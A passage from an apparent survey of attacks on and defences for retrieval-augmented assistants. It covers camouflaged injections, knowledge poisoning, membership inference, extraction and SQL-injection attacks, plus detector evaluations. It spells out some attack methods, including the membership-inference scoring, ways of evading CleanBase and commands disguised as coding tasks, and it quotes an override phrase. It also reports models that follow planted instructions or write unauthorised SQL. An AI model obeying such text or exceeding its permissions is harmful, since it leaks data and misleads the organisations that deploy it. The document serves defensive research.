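Pai tried to fix this by adding three camouflaged examples to the detector's prompt, one for each field. Recall on camouflaged payloads rose from 54.8% to 90.4% with Gemini but only from 11.1% to 19.4% with Llama. Recall on static payloads barely changed. Pai concludes that the stronger model can infer the pattern from a few examples and the weaker one can't, which fits the numbers. But the examples came from the same fields as the test, so the pump maker can't use this result to predict how Gemini would do on valve specifications.

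Pai also doesn't report false-positive rates, which are essential here because honest analysts recommend selling stocks in much the same words as the camouflaged payloads. A detector that flags confident recommendations will catch more of these payloads but may also flag many genuine reports. Without false-positive rates, readers can't tell whether the rise to 90.4% comes from ranking malicious documents above genuine ones more accurately or mostly from a lower threshold for flagging.

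The test is also small, with only 45 tasks, and its models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from early 2025, do not represent current ones. In the main results, recall on camouflaged payloads is 9.7% for Llama and 55.6% for Gemini, but Pai's account of the repair gives baselines of 11.1% and 54.8%. For Llama, these percentages correspond to 13 and 15 payloads caught out of about 135, and another passage gives 14. These inconsistencies are too small to affect the 84-point gap.

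In a side experiment, Pai had three copies of Llama debate each task and reports that camouflaged attacks succeeded 9.9 times as often as against a single copy. That comparison must use a baseline other than the 11.8% in the table, because 9.9 times 11.8% is more than 100%.

The camouflaged payloads may also be better than a typical attacker could write. Pai's threat model assumes that the attacker knows the field but hasn't seen the task or the document, while the program that wrote the payloads had read both. The pump maker's customer has probably read the public manuals but can't see the question a technician will ask next month. The detector's high recall on static payloads partly reflects familiar material, because three of its five examples were static injections.

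Pai's financial example also does not fit the term "injection" well. It contains an unwarranted conclusion but no command, so in the vocabulary used here it is closer to knowledge poisoning. It is an attack because an outsider put it there to change the answer, but nothing in the paragraph shows this. A detector can therefore interpret every word correctly and still classify the paragraph as clean.

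### Training on attacks and their harmless look-alikes

Adding three examples is a simple repair. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried a more thorough one, training a detector on many attacks written for a particular application. Their attacks are single prompts typed by a user, so the results apply only indirectly to stored documents, but they address the same problem of malicious text about an innocent subject.

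Each attack starts with a normal request for the application, changes the subject with a linking phrase, and ends with the malicious instruction. Kholkar and Ahuja took normal requests from six areas (shopping, Covid, films, stocks, travel and Python programming) and had GPT-4o rewrite the linking phrases to avoid familiar trigger words. One attack begins with a question about whether Covid causes loss of smell, continues with an invitation to pause and refocus, and ends with a request for help with a fake doctor's note. This example is at least partly harmful content rather than injection.

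The harmless look-alikes have the same structure as the attacks, but they contain trigger words from NotInject and their final instruction is safe and relevant, such as a request for flights with eco-friendly initiatives. A detector that depends on trigger words should miss the attacks and flag the look-alikes. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates across the six areas, in percent. CaptureGuard, the retrained detector, covers only stocks, films and Python.

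| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 15.0–30.6 | 27.1–82.3 |
| InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard) | 35.7–100 | 0.9–99.7 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0 | 24.1–100 |
| Deepset | 0–1.4 | 16.9–100 |
| Fmops | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B as a judge | 58.2–76.4 | 20.1–62.5 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 7.3–16.4 | 2.6–13.2 |
| CaptureGuard | 0–0.2 | 0–2.1 |

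Some detectors barely distinguished attacks from look-alikes. Fmops flagged nothing, and Prompt Guard 1 flagged every attack along with nearly every look-alike outside the Python set. GPT-4o did much better, but it had written much of the material, which Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge may have given it an advantage.

InjecGuard's figures are hard to believe. For stocks, it missed 99.84% of the attacks and flagged 99.12% of the look-alikes, so reversing its verdicts would make it an almost perfect detector. Its false-positive rate for Python is 0.88%, which adds up to exactly 100% with the 99.12% for stocks. Deepset's rates for stocks and travel, 83.14% and 16.86%, also add up to 100%. These coincidences suggest that the evaluation swapped labels in some runs. If it did so for InjecGuard on stocks and films, InjecGuard was already about as good as CaptureGuard on those two topics.

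CaptureGuard consists of three DeBERTa models, one for each area it covers, trained on the new examples and the public datasets behind InjecGuard. Its error rates are close to zero on test prompts from the same generator as the new examples, with the same structure and in the same area. It did worse than InjecGuard on two outside benchmarks, correctly classifying 79.0% of NotInject's harmless prompts, against 87.3% for InjecGuard, and scoring 75.0% against 76.1% on a broader set called WildGuard. On BIPIA's planted instructions it reached only 54.8%, though this was well above ProtectAI's detector.

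CaptureGuard receives only the prompt, so it is a text-only detector in the sense used here, although Kholkar and Ahuja call this approach context-aware. The deployment context went into the detector's training data. The pump maker could do the same with its own manuals and tickets, but it would need a separate model for each application and would have to retrain that model when the application changes.

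### What people plant on public web pages

Language models wrote the attacks in *CAPTURE* and in Pai's test, on researchers' instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) studied injections that people had planted on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Adding two sources that scan internet-facing servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

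Almost all of these injections are crude. About 99% are direct instructions to the model to drop its task for another, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template is a request for random numbers. Many injections come from website owners who want to disrupt or identify the programs that copy their pages. Only 13 of the 15,387 are meant to extract data.

Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and would have missed an email like the one in EchoLeak, so their results do not show that camouflaged attacks are rare. They describe their count as a lower bound that leaves out implicit, disguised and non-English wording. They did find many crude injections, so a detector that catches only those is still useful.

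It also shows that wording alone can't reliably identify even crude attacks. Of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, the checks confirmed 43% as prompt injections. The others included tutorials, documentation and news articles that discuss prompt injection. The reviewers had to read the surrounding text, and sometimes open the page in a browser, to tell whether a match was an instruction to a machine or a quotation of one. A company that keeps security training material in its database would face the same kind of false alarms.

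The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained 100 of the injections. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, but 1.1% when they received the HTML code. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. One likely reason for the difference between formats is that the code shows that a passage was hidden from human readers, whereas plain text mixes it with the rest of the page. The plain-text result matters for RAG systems because indexing commonly reduces files to plain text, which can remove this clue before the passage reaches any detector.

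The study examined only public pages, not internal databases, and Common Crawl has no access to a company's tickets or mailboxes. Much of what the study found has no counterpart in internal databases. Over half the injections were in technical headers that websites send with their pages, and text meant to confuse scrapers would serve no purpose in a ticket form. The nearest equivalent to the pump maker's hostile ticket note is text that visitors or outside contributors left on someone else's site, which made up 19% of the cases in Common Crawl. Across all three sources, 48 injections promoted a job candidate. Such text could reach an internal database whenever an employer stores applications for a model to screen.

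## User queries that are attacks only in a particular deployment

An attacker's query can also avoid suspicious wording, because a question that an honest employee would ask may be enough. Yao and colleagues give the example of a doctor who asks a hospital's assistant for the hospital's 2024 revenue, with details of its income. Without a safeguard, the system answers from financial records that the doctor has no right to see. A finance officer could ask the same question as part of their job.

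### One question, two roles

Suppose a text-only detector flags this query with probability a. For most detectors a is either 0 or 1, since the same input always gets the same verdict. The detector receives only the words, so it flags the doctor with probability a and the finance officer with probability a. It misses the doctor's breach with probability 1 − a and wrongly flags the finance officer with probability a, and

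(1 − a) + a = 1.

The detector's miss rate and false-positive rate on such queries always add up to 1. A detector that never flags the query lets every doctor through, and one that always flags it blocks every finance officer. Recall equals the false-positive rate at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. More training data can change how often the detector flags the query, but it can't make that rate depend on who sent it.

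If a share ρ of the people who send the query lack permission, no text-only detector can have an error rate below the smaller of ρ and 1 − ρ. For example, if one doctor without permission sends the query for every 19 finance officers with permission, the lowest possible error rate is 5%. A detector achieves this rate by letting everyone through, so all of its errors are breaches.

The argument applies only to identical queries. Doctors and finance officers may phrase their questions differently, and a detector could learn something from the difference, but a doctor who wants the figures can copy a finance officer's phrasing. The doctor may be curious rather than malicious, but the hospital loses control of its figures either way, and Yao and colleagues treat the case as unauthorised access.

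Whether this question is an attack depends on the asker's role only because the hospital keeps its accounts private and the search covers them. If the hospital published its accounts, or if the search excluded them for doctors, the doctor's question would be harmless too.

### Questions that reveal whether a document is there

In membership inference, the attacker may be allowed to ask each question. Suppose the pump maker's contractor has a draft settlement with a former employee and wants to know whether the company has the agreement on file. Asking the assistant directly would look suspicious, so the contractor can ask about details that the assistant could get only from the agreement.

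Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, automated this method. A language model first writes a short summary of the target document, including its key terms, so that the search will find the document if it is there. The model then writes 30 questions, normally with yes-or-no answers, that someone could answer from the document. Each query consists of the summary and one question. A second model answers the questions from the attacker's own copy, which gives the expected answers g₁, …, gₙ. The attacker sends the queries, collects the system's answers r₁, …, rₙ and computes

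S = (1/n) Σ (1[rᵢ = gᵢ] − λ · 1[rᵢ = "I don't know"]),

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one adds nothing, and an "I don't know" costs λ points, because it suggests that the search found nothing useful. With λ = 1, for example, 27 correct answers and one "I don't know" give a score of 0.87, while 9 correct answers and 15 "I don't know"s give −0.2. The attacker decides which scores count as evidence of membership by running the same procedure on documents known to be absent.

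The signal comes from the system working as intended. A good retriever finds the document that best matches a specific question, and a good model answers from that document, so an operator can't remove the signal without making the assistant worse at answering specific questions.

Naseh and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of scientific and medical documents with four language models, using 1,000 documents that were in each database and 1,000 that were not. AUROC ranged from 0.927 to 0.995. With a false positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 26% and 91% of the documents present, so its reliability varied more than its AUROC did. The weaker results came mainly from questions that the language model could answer without the document, such as whether spherical robots have a sealed outer shell. The terms of a private settlement are not general knowledge, so this attack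 may work better on an internal database than on published research.

The researchers also measured how often two detectors flagged the queries: Lakera's commercial guard against injections and jailbreaks, and GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples and instructed to separate natural queries from attempts to probe the system's context. The table gives the percentage of queries flagged for this attack and six earlier ones.

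| Attack | GPT-4o | Lakera |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction by asking for the context again | 92.8 | 13.4 |
| Extraction by asking for all preceding text | 100 | 58.4 |
| Extraction by role-play | 99.8 | 100 |
| Membership, asking directly | 100 | 16.0 |
| Membership, supplying half the document | 62.6 | 7.0 |
| Membership, asking for masked words | 92.8 | 97.4 |
| Membership, natural questions | 1.2 | 5.0 |

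The paper describes earlier attacks as almost always detected, which is fair for most of its GPT-4o results but not for Lakera's guard, which missed over 80% of the queries from three of the six earlier attacks. Lakera's guard also seems to have flagged 12.6% of ordinary questions to a medical chatbot. If so, it flagged those questions at a higher rate than queries from the paper's own attack.

These rates are for single queries, and the attack uses 30. If the verdicts were independent, GPT-4o would flag at least one query in 30% of attacks, and Lakera's guard would do so in 79%. The real figures are probably lower, because all 30 queries begin with the same summary, so a detector is likely to classify them alike. Blocking one or two of them would hardly change the score. But a detector with access to the user's earlier queries could look for this repetition, because few people ask 30 yes-or-no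 questions with the same opening.

Later attacks may have less of a pattern to detect. *Five Queries Are Enough* presents a method that needs only a few queries and no fixed template, and reports that current detectors either miss it or flag many harmless queries. Some systems answer even undisguised attack queries. Al-Lawati and Wang (2026), in *Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?*, achieved F1 scores of up to 0.993 on image databases by asking whether a submitted image matched any of the retrieved ones.

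### Extraction one question at a time

An attacker can also try to extract the whole collection by asking ordinary questions. The pump maker's contractor might ask for the pressure limit of one valve, then the next. The assistant is meant to answer such questions, and each answer reveals very little, but several hundred answers could give a competitor much of the service manual. No single query is suspicious, so a detector that judges one query at a time would miss the attack, even if it takes the contractor's role into account. The harm also depends on the database, since extracting a manual that is already public harms no one.

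IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack) automates this. The attacker's program lists topics that the database probably covers and sends the system a natural question about one of them. The program moves on to related topics if the answer is informative, and otherwise gives that topic less weight.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared IKEA with five other attacks on four databases, which held medical consultations, Enron corporate emails, Harry Potter text and Pokémon entries. The other five attacks steer the search in different ways, from random words to text optimised to retrieve passages unlike those already extracted. All five then give the model the same command to repeat what it has retrieved, whereas IKEA gives no such command.

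One of the four defences in the benchmark is a query-intent filter, a language model that judges whether each query is malicious without being given any examples. The filter blocked most queries from the five attacks that contain a command but was ineffective against IKEA. As Qi and colleagues explain, it relies on malicious intent being visible in the query text. Its success against the other five is also weaker evidence of its ability than it appears, because they share a command and the filter may have recognised the same wording each time.

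The drawback of IKEA's disguise is that the model usually answers its questions in new words instead of copying the passages. On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, the answers to IKEA scored 1.98 out of 100 for word overlap with the retrieved passages, compared with 100 for the answers to random words followed by the command. The low overlap would matter to someone pirating a novel, but much less to the pump maker, because a paraphrase can still reveal its secret pressure limit.

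Qi and colleagues got the strongest protection from a similarity threshold, which discards retrieved passages that don't resemble the query closely enough. They measured the distinct passages each attack reached as a share of all passages retrieved. The threshold reduced this share from 60.9% to 24.0% for the attack with optimised text, but IKEA's share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. IKEA's share can rise without the attack reaching more passages, because the threshold also reduces the total retrieved. Still, the result shows that IKEA's questions resemble the database's contents closely enough to pass the threshold. Stricter thresholds stopped nearly all the attacks but greatly reduced the system's ability to find relevant passages.

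Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, tested six attacks across 14 language models and four databases, with 200 queries per attack. If each of N queries retrieves k passages, an attack can expose at most kN different passages. Let C be the share of this maximum that the search actually retrieved, and T the share of queries for which the answer reproduced more than half of at least one retrieved passage. Zhang and colleagues found that

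leakage ≈ T × C,

where leakage is the share of the maximum that appeared in the answers. One attack on the Enron emails, for example, had a C of 88.4% and a T of 100% with Gemini 3 Flash, and leakage was 88.3%. With DeepSeek-V3, C was still 75.4%, but T was only 12.0%. The formula predicts leakage of 9.0%, and the measured figure was 6.8%. The attack reached most of the same amount of material in both systems, and the difference came from how often the model copied it.

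Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more. The correlation was 0.578, so this ability accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. The wording of the command also mattered a great deal. GPT-5.1 copied passages in response to at least 84.5% of queries that ended with a short request to repeat the context, but at most 21.0% of those with a long, emphatic order. DeepSeek-V3 showed the opposite pattern, copying passages for at most 13.7% of queries with the short request and at least 97.3% of those with the long order. An operator who tests a model against only one of these attacks could therefore misjudge its safety.

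Other design choices changed leakage as well:

| Choice | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting documents into fixed-length, overlapping pieces | Least extraction of the three ways of indexing | Qi and colleagues |
| Storing facts as pairs of entities and their relation | More sensitive information extracted per word | Qi and colleagues |
| Rewriting queries before the search | Wider coverage, even for poorly designed attacks | Zhang and colleagues |
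| Reordering the retrieved passages by relevance | Little change | Zhang and colleagues |
| Summarising passages before the model answers | Less leakage, but answers less faithful to the sources | Zhang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues also tested an intent detector based on GPT-4.1-mini, which removes suspected commands and passes on the rest of the query. On a financial database with DeepSeek-V3, the detector reduced leakage to 2.0% or less for every attack, from initial rates of 7.3% to 57.5%. IKEA's leakage fell from 13.6% to 0.3%, which seems to contradict the finding that IKEA evades intent filters. The detector probably caught a command that Zhang and colleagues had added to IKEA's questions so that they could compare IKEA with the other attacks.

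The researchers then disguised the command as part of a programming task. With the detector still running, leakage was between 12.6% and 59.6%. Adding a filter that compared each answer with the retrieved passages reduced it to between 5.0% and 30.0%.

A text-only detector could probably be trained to catch more of these disguised commands, because few honest users ask for every retrieved passage as part of a coding exercise. That training would not help it classify a question about one valve. The operator would have to look at the whole series of questions, and an attacker who wants most of a database may need to send many. In an extended test by Zhang and colleagues, one attack covered 30.4% of a database after 500 queries and 83.7% after 6,000. A contractor who sends 6,000 questions should be easy to notice, but one who wants only the valve specifications could stop much sooner.

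### Requests that become database commands

Companies usually keep payroll and customer records in database tables rather than documents. To answer a question about these records, an assistant's language model can translate the question into SQL, the standard language for querying such databases. Other software then runs the SQL, and the model puts the result into words. The effect of a request therefore depends on the schema, which defines the database's tables and columns, and on the privileges of the account that runs the SQL.

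In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot for a job-listings site with GPT-3.5 and LangChain, a toolkit for connecting language models to other software. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of SQL statement. When a user asked in plain English to change someone else's phone number, the model wrote the SQL and the database ran it. A request for the contents of the user table revealed everyone's details. These attacks, along with one that deleted a table, succeeded in all 30 attempts.

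Pedro and colleagues then added restrictions to the model's prompt, but direct requests could still bypass them every time. They also planted text in a database record so that the chatbot would mislead another user who later asked an ordinary question. This attack worked every time when the chatbot could run one SQL query per question, and 60% of the time when it could run several.

A newer model than GPT-3.5 might refuse more of these requests, but a model that always refused them would be useless to a personnel clerk who needs an assistant to change phone numbers. A detector also cannot rely on finding SQL in the user's message. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) notes that a malicious prompt can consist entirely of plain language.

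The same request can be harmless if the assistant's database account has fewer permissions. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an assistant for Chicago's crime records that connects to the database through a read-only account. One version doesn't check the SQL it generates, but a request to delete a table, like the one that destroyed data on the job site, would still fail because the account can't change any data.

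*DRL* (2026) describes software that sits between a language model and a company database, limits which parts of the schema the model receives, and checks the SQL before it runs. It would stop or rewrite a request for all customer records if the query would put too much load on the database. By design, it offers no protection if the assistant's database account has access to more data than the assistant needs, even if that access is read-only. For example, if the account can read the payroll table, leaving that table out of the model's prompt doesn't remove the account's access to it.

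Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, built a dataset in which the right verdict on a question depends on who asks it. They started with 3,160 questions about 53 databases, each with a reference SQL query. A language model proposed roles and permissions for each database, and human reviewers checked them. Combining the questions with the roles produced 21,502 cases, or about seven per question. If Perm(Y*) is the set of permissions that the reference query Y* needs, and Πᵣ is the set that role r has, the correct verdict is

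allow if Perm(Y*) ⊆ Πᵣ; otherwise deny.

A permission covers one operation on one column, such as reading salaries. In one example, a sales analyst asks which departments have the highest average sales revenue per employee. The analyst may read the sales table but not the employee table, where this database stores departments. The question sounds routine, but answering it requires data the analyst isn't allowed to read. If the sales table had its own department column, the analyst could get an answer. A detector given the analyst's role but not the schema couldn't tell these cases apart.

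The rule is sometimes stricter than necessary because it depends on a single reference query for each question. If another query could answer the question using only permitted columns, the dataset would still label the case "deny".

Telling a language model the role's permissions doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Fei and Yang put the permissions in the prompt and found that many systems, especially those using openly available models, still often generated unauthorised SQL. Sometimes a model applied the rules correctly in its reasoning and then wrote a query that broke them.

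A system can leak private data even if it follows the permissions perfectly. Fei and Yang give the example of a user who can't read the salary column but can read hourly wages and hours worked. The user can ask for both and work out the salary range. Their benchmark doesn't cover this kind of leak, and its rule would allow both questions.

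## Detectors that compare retrieved text with the query or with the rest of the database

A planted ticket note that reads like a genuine one may still be detectable when compared with other text. Some detectors read the note together with the technician's question and look for instructions unrelated to the question. Others compare documents with one another to find near-copies, because the customer may have put several into the database. None of these detectors takes into account who is asking, so they would not stop the doctor who asks for the hospital's revenue.

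### The question and the passages as one input

In October 2026, Rai published nokast-secureRAG, a detector built on a language model with about half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an operator's own hardware. The model takes the user's query and the retrieved text, writes a short explanation of how they relate, and then gives one of three labels: safe, suspicious or malicious-instruction. Rai assumes that the user is honest, so any attack must be in the retrieved text.

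Suppose a technician asks how to reset a pump controller, and the search returns a manual page that says to delete all stored readings. That instruction is part of the answer. If the technician asks about travel claims and the search returns a ticket note containing the same instruction, it is probably aimed at the assistant.

Labelling thousands of such pairs by hand would be expensive, so Rai used larger language models. The teacher, a model with 35 billion parameters, wrote 5,233 records, each with a query, retrieved text and a label. About 60% were safe. In the malicious records, the teacher always put the attack in the retrieved text, for instance in a footer or an HTML comment. Rai calls one of the four attack families "poisoning", but none of the records trains the detector to recognise false facts.

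A model with 120 billion parameters from a different family, the judge, then labelled every record without access to the teacher's labels. Their labels matched on 95.0% of the records, and Rai set the other 260 aside. Agreement is a useful check, although two language models can make the same mistake. Rai then fine-tuned the small model on 3,835 of the records with matching labels, which took less than 15 minutes on a single machine.

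Rai tested the result on 659 other agreed records and on 120 flip pairs. A flip pair is two test cases that share a sentence, which is harmless in one and malicious in the other. For each pair, the teacher wrote a command and placed it in one document where it belonged and in another where it hijacked the assistant. A detector scores on a pair only if it labels both cases correctly. All figures in the table are percentages.

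| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Flip pairs with both cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4 | 2.6 | 75.0 |
| ProtectAI, second version | 88.8 | 7.0 | 54.2 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 90.0 | 69.0 | 9.2 |
| Pattern rules | 68.8 | 12.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 43.7 | 45.9 | 26.7 |
| The small model before fine-tuning | 11.6 | 5.9 | 11.7 |

The pattern rules and the three public detectors received only the retrieved text. Rai attributes Prompt Guard's many false alarms to this, arguing that without the query an ordinary instruction looks just like an injected one. But ProtectAI's detector also lacked the query and flagged only 7.0% of the harmless records, so most of Prompt Guard's false alarms must have another cause.

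These results come from one author's test, and the same generator produced the training and test records. Rai found no near-duplicates, and 79.9% of the four-word sequences in the test attacks did not occur in the training attacks. However, the attack templates recur. For example, the same override command appears in a paper's abstract in one set and in a list of symptoms in the other. The small model was trained on attacks from this generator and the public detectors were not, so the test can't separate the benefit of using the query from the benefit of training on similar attacks. When Rai removed the query, recall on the 659 records barely changed. The three public detectors also date from 2024, and newer text-only detectors are much better.

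The flip pairs are a harder test because a detector can't do well by flagging everything. A detector that gives every case the same verdict gets half the individual cases right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets about a quarter of the pairs right. Llama Guard's 26.7% is therefore about as good as guessing. Prompt Guard's scores imply that it got exactly one case right in 108 of the 120 pairs, mostly because it flagged both cases. Rai's detector got both cases right in 90 pairs and one case right in the other 30.

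Rai considers the flip pairs the most direct evidence for using the query, arguing that a detector without it must give the shared sentence the same label in both cases. That would be true if the detector received only the sentence, but the public detectors received the whole passage, and the two passages in a pair differ. ProtectAI's detector got 65 pairs right this way. Rai does not report the fine-tuned model's results on the flip pairs without the query, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from using the query.

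The labels of the flip pairs are also less certain than those of the other test records. The judge disagreed with the teacher on at least one case in about half the pairs, so Rai scored all 120 by the teacher's labels alone. Rai considers these labels reliable because the teacher wrote each case to be harmless or malicious. But the judge disagreed with the teacher on 4% of the training records and 11% of the test records, which include all the flip pairs. A command written to be out of place may not have looked that way to another reader.

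A single check takes a median of 404 milliseconds with ordinary software and 293 milliseconds with software optimised for serving, while Rai's target was under 100 milliseconds. The model spends most of this time writing its explanation, which averages about 36 words. Checking 32 cases at once reduces the average to 37 milliseconds per case, but this doesn't help one technician waiting for an answer. A version that gives only the label might be fast enough, but Rai has not tested one.

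The detector missed nearly all of the false passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain no instructions.

### A store of labelled examples

A detector can also look up its own reference material. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes ADRAG, a guard developed at Apple that judges whether a user's request is harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a music application for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed", and a guard with no record of the title may block the request as unsafe.

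ADRAG keeps a store of earlier requests, each labelled safe or unsafe. When a new request x arrives, the guard F finds the K stored requests most similar to it and reads them together with their labels. Its verdict is

ŷ = F(x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)).

If the store contains a similar request about the song that is labelled safe, the guard can let the new one through. The operator can correct a false alarm by adding an example, without retraining the model. The pump maker could do the same for technicians who ask how to bleed a slave cylinder, a normal maintenance job.

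ADRAG's store holds safety examples. It never searches the protected database, so it can't detect whether a request would expose the payroll records or the manuals. The only part of the deployment context it uses is the application's purpose, which its examples can reflect. Guo and colleagues tested it mainly on harmful requests, hate speech and jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence of how well it detects instructions planted in documents.

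New examples come from user reports, staff reviews and a language model that follows a written safety policy. A human-reported example enters the store only if a minimum number of labels agree and none disagrees. Even a correct example can mislead the guard. Guo and colleagues note that a search on a harmless remark about disliking the colour black might return a racist sentence with similar wording. They therefore trained a larger model to give the right verdict even when the examples were irrelevant, altered or contradictory, then trained a smaller model to imitate it.

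The smaller model has 149 million parameters and answers in under 6 milliseconds, including the search, at 300 requests per second. On the eight benchmarks that Guo and colleagues class as outside the training data, its average F1 is 0.849, compared with 0.862 for WildGuard, a safety model with seven billion parameters, and 0.775 for Llama Guard 3. These benchmarks may not have been entirely new to the guard. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers filled the store from the training part of each dataset, so the guard could look up labelled requests from the same collection as the test.

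The examples seem to account for little of the performance. On the same eight benchmarks, the 395-million-parameter version of ADRAG averages 0.861, while an ordinary classifier of the same size with no store averages 0.842. In a separate comparison with a narrower training set, average F1 was 0.557 without examples, 0.563 with them, and 0.600 when the training also included misleading examples.

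On Dynahate, a collection of hate speech, adding examples without the special training lowered F1 from 0.528 to 0.471, and 71% of the examples retrieved there had the opposite label from the request. The version without special training also used a strict similarity threshold, and in five of the six collections fewer than half the requests received any example. The later rise to 0.600 may therefore come partly from supplying more examples.

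### Near-copies in the database

A customer who wants a false pressure limit to override the one in the manual has a reason to plant it several times, because the planted notes can then make up most of the k retrieved passages. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for this repetition by examining the whole database before anyone asks a question. It needs no labelled attacks, and because it does not look for instructions, it can catch false statements as well as commands.

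The program works in three steps:

1. It converts each document into an embedding and links it to the k documents most similar to it, with k normally set to 10. Each link carries the similarity of its two documents.
2. It takes a random half of the links, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and sets a threshold τ = μ + zσ. With the usual z of 2.5, it then removes every link that does not exceed the threshold.
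3. It searches the remaining graph for cliques, meaning groups of at least three documents in which every document has a link to every other. It flags all the documents in these groups.

Suppose that μ is 0.62 and σ is 0.10 across the pump maker's database, so τ is 0.87. The customer has planted three notes (P1, P2 and P3) that give the same false limit for a valve. The nearby documents in the graph are the genuine manual page (M), a genuine ticket about the valve (T), and the 2024 and 2025 editions of a service bulletin (B1 and B2).

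| Link | Similarity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| P1–P2 | 0.93 | Kept |
| P1–P3 | 0.91 | Kept |
| P2–P3 | 0.90 | Kept |
| T–P1 | 0.88 | Kept |
| T–P2 | 0.83 | Removed |
| M–P1 | 0.84 | Removed |
| M–B1 | 0.79 | Removed |
| B1–B2 | 0.95 | Kept |

The three planted notes form a triangle, so CleanBase flags them. The legitimate ticket is linked only to P1, so it is in no triangle and stays in the database. The two bulletins are more alike than any two of the planted notes, but they also stay because two documents can't form a triangle.

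CleanBase would make errors if this example changed slightly. If the pump maker adds a 2026 edition of the bulletin that closely resembles the other two, the three editions form a triangle and CleanBase flags them all. If the customer plants only P1 and P2, CleanBase flags neither. If the customer plants all three notes but rewords P3 until its similarity to P2 falls to 0.86, the notes no longer form a triangle and all three stay in the database.

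Jin and colleagues also derive limits on the error rates. Let s be the probability that two documents planted for the same question are similar enough to pass the threshold. With at least three planted documents, and if the first step loses none of their links, the bound on the share that CleanBase misses is

1 − s³,

because a triangle needs three links. The bound is 14% if s is 0.95 but 66% if s is 0.7, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the planted documents become less alike.

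The researchers tested nine attacks on six public collections of about 5,000 to 5.4 million documents. For comparison, they ran Prompt Guard 1 and DataSentinel, a 2025 injection detector, on each document separately. The table gives averages over the six collections, in percent. The attacker has no access to the retriever in the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, but uses it to optimise each document in the white-box version. Phantom plants passages that respond to a trigger in the user's question.

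| | Prompt Guard 1 | DataSentinel | CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 27.9 | 0.4 | 1.6–1.9 |
| Recall, five attacks with explicit instructions | 99.9–100 | 30.2–81.0 | 98.0–100 |
| Recall, black-box PoisonedRAG | 64.4 | 1.6 | 94.3 |
| Recall, white-box PoisonedRAG | 55.2 | 2.8 | 65.8 |
| Recall, Phantom | 70.6 | 0.8 | 83.5 |

CleanBase has the best balance of the three, especially against passages that contain no conspicuous command. On one collection, removing the documents it flagged reduced the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 97% to 6%. Recall is lower for the white-box version because that attack adapts each document to the question separately, so the documents are less alike. On a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, CleanBase caught only 27.4% of the white-box attack's documents.

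Even a false-positive rate below 2% means losing many honest documents. On the largest question-answering collection, the rate was 4.0%, which meant that about 209,000 honest documents were flagged. Jin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because other documents contain the same information. To test this, they wrote questions from honest documents that at least one of the three detectors had flagged. With CleanBase, the search found the source document for 85.0% of these questions, compared with 93.8% without it, and answer quality hardly changed.

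That test favors CleanBase more than it appears to. Prompt Guard flagged more than a quarter of all benign documents, so most of the questions probably came from documents that it had wrongly flagged and CleanBase had kept. Another weakness of the argument from redundancy is that CleanBase flags documents because they resemble others and then removes the entire group, so it would remove all three editions of the bulletin.

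None of the six collections is a company archive. The pump maker has contracts based on one template, monthly reports with the same headings, and successive editions of each manual. These would probably form many cliques of legitimate documents, so a person should review flagged groups before deleting them.

CleanBase's performance also depends on its settings. Without the threshold in the second step, it flagged more than 99% of legitimate documents in the two collections tested. Changing the embedding model reduced recall for black-box PoisonedRAG on the Wikipedia passages from 90.4% to 7.4%. The weaker model also produced fewer false alarms, so an operator would have to plant test attacks in a copy of its database to notice the failure. CleanBase took one minute to check a collection of 57,638 documents, compared with 13 minutes for Prompt Guard and more than ten hours for DataSentinel.

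CleanBase depends on the attacker planting several similar documents. On the finance collection, reducing the number per question from five to two lowered the success of black-box PoisonedRAG from 42% to 29%, and CleanBase then gave no protection. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can also plant five documents that differ more from one another. CleanBase missed 96.1% of these, and the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% without any defence. Evasion does make the attack less effective, and Jin and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence of robustness, but the attack with more varied documents still works more than a third of the time.

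### Variety among the passages for one question

*EcoSafeRAG* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to detect even a single planted passage among those retrieved for a question. Two passages may contradict each other in just one sentence, such as one giving the number of episodes in a television season. Those sentences alone don't show which is false, so the program examines the text around them.

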